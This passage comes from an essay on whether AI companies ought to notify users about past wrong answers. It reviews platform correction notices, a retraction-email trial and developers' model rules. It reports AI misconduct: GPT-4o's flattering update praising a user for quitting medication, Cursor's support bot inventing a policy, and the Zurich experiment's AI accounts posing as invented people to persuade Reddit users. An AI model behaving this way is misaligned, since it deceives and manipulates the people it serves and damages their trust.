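Twitter first planned to email 677,775 people, but by the end of the month it had notified about 1.4 million. According to BuzzFeed News, the larger group included people who had replied to the Russian propaganda accounts, some of whom were presumably arguing with them. BuzzFeed News and Fortune (2018) both reported that it also included people who had opted out of most of Twitter's emails. The American and European rules on safety messages make exceptions for danger, which wouldn't cover a notice about a tweet someone liked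 in 2016, though Twitter could argue that people who switch off product updates aren't thinking about Russian propaganda.

Twitter planned to survey a small group of the people it emailed, but its announcement included no data on what anyone believed or did afterwards. In a footnote, it admitted that it had at first misidentified 228 accounts as Russian and now associated them with Venezuela. If it had already emailed anyone because of those accounts, those emails needed correcting.

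The same agency had been active on Facebook, which in late 2017 opened a help page where users could check whether they had liked or followed one of the agency's pages. Like any correction log, the page reached only people who thought to look.

### Facebook's notices about removed posts

In April 2020, Facebook began contacting people who had liked, reacted to or commented on Covid-19 posts that it had removed because it thought they could cause imminent physical harm, such as posts claiming that drinking bleach cures the virus. Rosen (2020), in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, announced that these people would see a message in their News Feed linking to a World Health Organization page that debunked common myths. They had not asked for these messages, though the messages appeared in an app they had already opened.

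Facebook did not write to everyone who had only seen a removed post. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee that May, Facebook (2020) said it did not want to draw attention to false claims among people who might not have noticed them. An AI developer has less need to worry about this when the user asked the question herself, as the woman in the medicine case did. The concern is stronger for the man in the iron case, who may have forgotten the spinach.

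Engagement is also weak evidence of belief, so it is a poor way to choose whom to contact. Someone who commented "this is nonsense, please don't drink bleach" would have met Facebook's criteria, while someone who believed the post but didn't interact with it would not. A developer that wrote only to users who had thanked the assistant for its answer would make similar mistakes.

Facebook's first messages about COVID-19 misinformation were so vague that critics widely panned them, according to Engadget's *Facebook adds new notifications for COVID-19 misinformation*. Although Facebook had tested several versions on small groups, measuring how many people clicked and what they reported about the messages, people did not understand why they were receiving them. A product manager, Valerio Magliulo, later conceded that "there wasn't a clear link" between each message and the post it concerned,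 in comments that Android Community took from Fast Company.

In December 2020, Facebook replaced the messages with personal notifications. According to Business Standard, they read, "We removed a post you liked that had false ..." Users who clicked on the notification saw a thumbnail of the post, where they had come across it, how they had responded, and why Facebook had removed it. They could then read more about the virus or unfollow the page that had posted the claim. In Rosen's example, the explanation identifies the false claim, that Covid-19 doesn't exist, without arguing against it. The notice was therefore closer to a retraction than to an attempt to persuade the user, although Facebook was withdrawing somebody else's claim.

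The redesign showed people exactly what the message was about, which Twitter's email had not done. This may well have helped, since specific corrections have tended to work better in experiments, but neither Facebook's announcement nor its letter to the committee included figures on whether users' beliefs changed. A high click-through rate would show only that people were curious about the notification.

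In February 2021, Facebook added the claim that Covid-19 was man-made to the list of falsehoods it removed. That May, it stopped removing the claim, citing continuing investigations into the origin of the virus. Under its rules at the time, a user who liked such a post between those dates could have received a notice calling it false. In his May update, Rosen didn't mention telling those users that Facebook had changed its policy on the claim. A developer that sends corrections therefore needs a record of them as well as of its original answers, because some of the corrections may later turn out to be wrong.

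### Community Notes that disappear

On X, formerly Twitter, the Community Notes system lets volunteers attach a note to a misleading post, and X displays the note once enough volunteers who usually disagree with one another have rated it helpful. In February 2023, the company began alerting people who had liked, replied to or retweeted a post that later received a note. Engadget's *Twitter will now alert you if a tweet you interacted with* quotes the company's promise of "a heads up" with context that users might otherwise miss. X later extended the alerts to its most popular posts, according to Social Media Today. Adiele's *Meta Expands Community Notes With Alerts on Corrected Posts* (2025) reports that Meta introduced similar alerts in September 2025.

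These alerts exist because notes tend to arrive late. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) describes a study of 237,180 cascades, each consisting of a post with a note and its reposts. Notes reduced the spread of posts once attached, but often appeared after the early stage when posts spread fastest. Many people therefore see a post without its note and learn of the note only if someone tells them. The researchers measured how notes affect the spread of posts, which provides little evidence on whether a later alert changes the mind of someone who believed the post.

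X waits until a note has been visible for 24 hours before alerting people who engaged with the post, which filters out some notes that don't last. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) examined 43,782 notes displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2 per cent later lost their helpful rating and disappeared. Notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to disappear. Once a note was displayed, volunteers who usually disagreed with its writer increasingly voted against it, and the researchers' simulations suggest that this accounts for a substantial part of the losses.

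An accurate note can therefore still disappear. The 30.2 per cent figure also covers every note that X displayed, including any that disappeared within the 24 hours, so it is not the share of alerts that became obsolete. But a user who opens an alert late may find no note, and one who read the note promptly may never learn that it has gone. In the medicine case, a developer can avoid this problem by relying on published guidance about the two drugs. In the essay case, a better test could easily change the developer's estimate of the slant, so a disclosure should state how sure the developer is.

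In July 2026, Elon Musk announced that X would start sending these corrections as chat messages, but he gave no date. Engadget suggests that a message would be harder to ignore than a notification. Messages would also be more intrusive, and users could soon tire of them, since X would apparently send them for every kind of error.

### A randomised trial of correction emails

None of the platforms published a comparison between people who received a notice and similar people who didn't. Researchers at Oxford made such a comparison, using scientists who had cited papers that journals later retracted. A retracted paper can keep collecting citations for years, and authors who cited it before the retraction may never hear about it. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *RetractoBot* finds such authors and emails them automatically.

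In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly divided 15,921 retracted articles into two groups. For one group, a program called RetractoBot emailed authors who had cited the articles, using publicly available addresses. It sent no emails for the other group. These authors had not agreed to be contacted. The program delivered 246,749 emails in January and February 2024, and the researchers counted new citations of the articles for a year, starting that May.

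The emails did not significantly change the mean citation rate. The estimated effect was −0.007, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.055 to 0.041, so any average effect was probably small. Yet of the 15,667 people who answered a survey question in the email, 80.6 per cent had not known about any of the retractions it listed before reading it.

The result was probably disappointing partly because the trial counted everyone's citations but emailed only people who had already cited the article. Most scientists who have cited a paper once don't plan to cite it again, and its next citation may well come from someone who never got an email. The trial is therefore better evidence that emailing past citers doesn't reduce citations of retracted papers than that recipients ignored the emails. DeVito and colleagues add that reference-management software increasingly flags retracted papers,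 which may have reduced citations in both groups. Unlike a typical recipient, the woman in the medicine case can act on a warning at once because she takes her tablets every day.

Of 482 substantive replies from recipients, 57.7 per cent were positive about the project, and the others were neutral, negative, mixed or hard to classify. RetractoBot had some advantages over a company writing about its own errors. It was not at fault, its message was about the recipient's profession, and anyone could look up what it reported. There was about one survey response for every 16 emails, so the views of most recipients are unknown.

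In an earlier project, Alison Avenell's team emailed researchers whose publications were affected by retracted trials to ask whether they thought any action was needed. *Retracted papers* (The Publication Plan, 2023) reports that just over half replied, and 80 per cent of those were unsure what to do or did not intend to amend their work. Some said their work was too old or they had no time to repeat the analysis. Others said removing one trial wouldn't alter their findings, which may have been true. A year later, a journal had retracted one of the publications and eight more had warnings, but only four of the warnings linked directly to the affected paper.

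These authors had accepted that a source was bad but kept their conclusions. The student in the essay case might do the same after learning about the slant. The experience also suggests that a correction should tell people what they can do, since researchers who don't know how to amend an old review are likely to leave it alone.

### AI accounts on Reddit

The best-known attempt to change people's minds with AI without telling them took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 comments there written by language models. Some of their accounts used invented identities, including a trauma counsellor, a male rape survivor, and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, a model first guessed the person's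 age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

The users had asked other people for counterarguments, and the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The users had not agreed to take part in an experiment, but the researchers told their models in a prompt that the users had given informed consent and donated their data. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

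In March 2025, the researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment they had finished. The moderators complained to the university and, on 26 April, published a post explaining the study and listing accounts the researchers had used. The researchers do not appear to have written individually to the people they had argued with. Anyone who read the post could check whether one of the accounts had replied to them, but people who had left the forum or missed the post would still believe they had been talking to, for example, a trauma counsellor.

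Many users were furious. The moderators said people did not come to the forum "to be experimented upon", and they asked the university to stop the researchers from publishing. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer called the experiment deeply wrong both morally and legally. The researchers defended it as a way to learn about a serious risk under realistic conditions. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results. A draft had reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as those of ordinary users.

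That figure came from the forum's custom of awarding a "delta" to anyone who changes your view. The AI accounts received more than 100. Unlike the developer in the essay case, the researchers could therefore identify particular people who said they had changed their minds, and the comment that had persuaded each of them. They could have written to each person to disclose exactly what had happened. For example, they might have told a user that no trauma counsellor had written the comment, that the experience it described was invented, and that a model had guessed her politics before replying.

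Such a message would not necessarily give her reason to return to her old view. Invented testimony is worthless as evidence, so she should disregard it. But the same comment might also contain a sound argument about, say, the cost of prisons, which would be just as sound coming from a machine. She could separate the two only if she could still read the comment. No one has published a count of how many people withdrew a delta or went back to their earlier opinion after learning about the experiment. Users were angry about the deception, and they could be just as angry whether or not they still held the opinion it had produced.

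### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, the day before the moderators' post, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it agreed with almost anything, and shared screenshots of it praising absurd business ideas and congratulating someone on giving up their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It later explained that the training had used a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests and early user ratings looked good.

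OpenAI published an explanation on 29 April and a fuller one on 2 May. It admitted that the model had flattered people, fed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts. The explanations were frank and described the fault more precisely than Twitter's email had. OpenAI also promised to announce future changes to its models, even subtle ones. But it didn't mention, in either explanation, sending individual messages to people who had used the faulty model or putting a notice inside the affected conversations. A user who didn't follow technology news could have carried on with a plan the model had praised, without learning that the model had praised nearly everyone's plans.

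OpenAI could have shown a notice to everyone who had chatted with that version with little difficulty. But ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time, and most recipients would have had little to correct, which was also a drawback of the notices the attorneys general later demanded. Searching chats for people like the man in the discovery case would have been intrusive. A short banner at the top of each affected chat would have been a reasonable compromise, because it would have reached people who returned to the conversation they were relying on without disturbing anyone else.

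Companies do write to individual users about problems other than wrong answers. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some subscribers' payment details to other users. OpenAI identified and contacted the people affected, who were about 1.2 per cent of the subscribers active during a nine-hour period. Data breach laws and long practice encourage such messages, but no comparable law covers wrong answers.

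There is no well-known case of an AI company writing to individual users because an old answer was false. A company could have sent such messages without attracting much attention, particularly if they went to a few business customers. One better-documented correction came from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. In April 2025, its support bot told a developer that each subscription covered only one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the bot had invented this policy and that the claim spread on Reddit and Hacker News. A co-founder, Michael Truell, then wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy."

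Truell's reply clearly retracted the claim, gave the right answer and identified an AI bot as the source of the error. It reached people who were following the argument online, but the report doesn't describe any search for other customers who had been told the same thing. The correction was also unusually easy to make. Customers were complaining in public, whereas the woman in the medicine case has no reason to complain until she bleeds. The company was also the authority on its own policy, and it could lose subscriptions for as long as the claim stood.

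### What developers tell their models to do

Even if companies seldom follow up with users, their models might do so when a user returns. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. The first version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, came out in May 2024 and contained a rule headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind", under which the assistant should inform people and not influence them. In one example, a user insists that the earth is flat. The assistant states the scientific consensus once and drops the subject when the user says he doesn't want to argue. OpenAI acknowledged open questions about this rule, including how far the assistant was responsible for upholding shared facts.

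In its 2025 versions, OpenAI replaced that heading with a rule against having an agenda. The assistant may disagree with a user and point out a mistake, but it must not steer her through manipulation, selective emphasis or the omission of relevant facts. The essay case would breach this rule if the assistant's slant amounted to an agenda, though "agenda" is a poor word for a slant that nobody intended. OpenAI also asks the assistant not to flatter people. It should disclose anything it has done that the user would find surprising, including when this conflicts with its earlier statements, and offer to help fix the problem.

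In its constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be honest about its mistakes and to share relevant information by default unless other considerations outweigh this. Claude may influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should help them reason well by their own standards. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. An open correction would easily pass this test, but one that relied on a lonely user's affection for Claude might not.

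Models don't always behave as such documents describe. One part of *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 models correct misinformation without being asked. In each of 500 tests, a simulated user sent a paragraph of information containing one false statement and made no request. Another model marked the reply, deducting points for specified faults. The average score was 39.6 per cent, and xAI's models did best with 50.6 per cent. These figures are average marks, not the proportion of errors corrected. Models from every other developer typically neither mentioned the false statement nor repeated it as true.

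The user supplied the false statement in these tests, so the results don't show how readily a model would correct its own errors. The tests also consist of single messages, and the newest models in them date from 2025. But a model that doesn't point out an error in the message it is answering seems unlikely to look for one in last month's chat. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that the model may have the relevant knowledge but not mention it because training has taught it to go along with the user.

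The benchmark also tests whether models respect a user's own values. Simulated users described an odd preference, such as a fondness for palindromes, and a decision in which it conflicted with a conventional priority like money. Models lost marks for steering the user towards the conventional choice. Anthropic's models supported users' agency best overall but did worst on this test, scoring 25.1 per cent against an average of 42.1 per cent. These models all predate the constitution, and few real users base decisions on such odd preferences. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about letting a model decide which of a user's opinions need correcting. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as targets, since people reasonably disagree about what supporting someone's agency requires.

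Neither OpenAI's 2025 rules nor Anthropic's constitution appears to say what should happen when a mistake comes to light after a conversation has ended. Their general principles give some guidance if the model can see the old exchange. They call for volunteering important information and admitting mistakes, so if the woman in the medicine case comes back for a soup recipe, the model should tell her about the two drugs before giving her the recipe. This depends on her coming back and on the model noticing its old answer.

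If she doesn't, only the company can decide to search its records and write to her, and rules for a model's behaviour do not bind the company. OpenAI's terms of use instead warn that answers may be wrong and make users responsible for checking them before relying on them.
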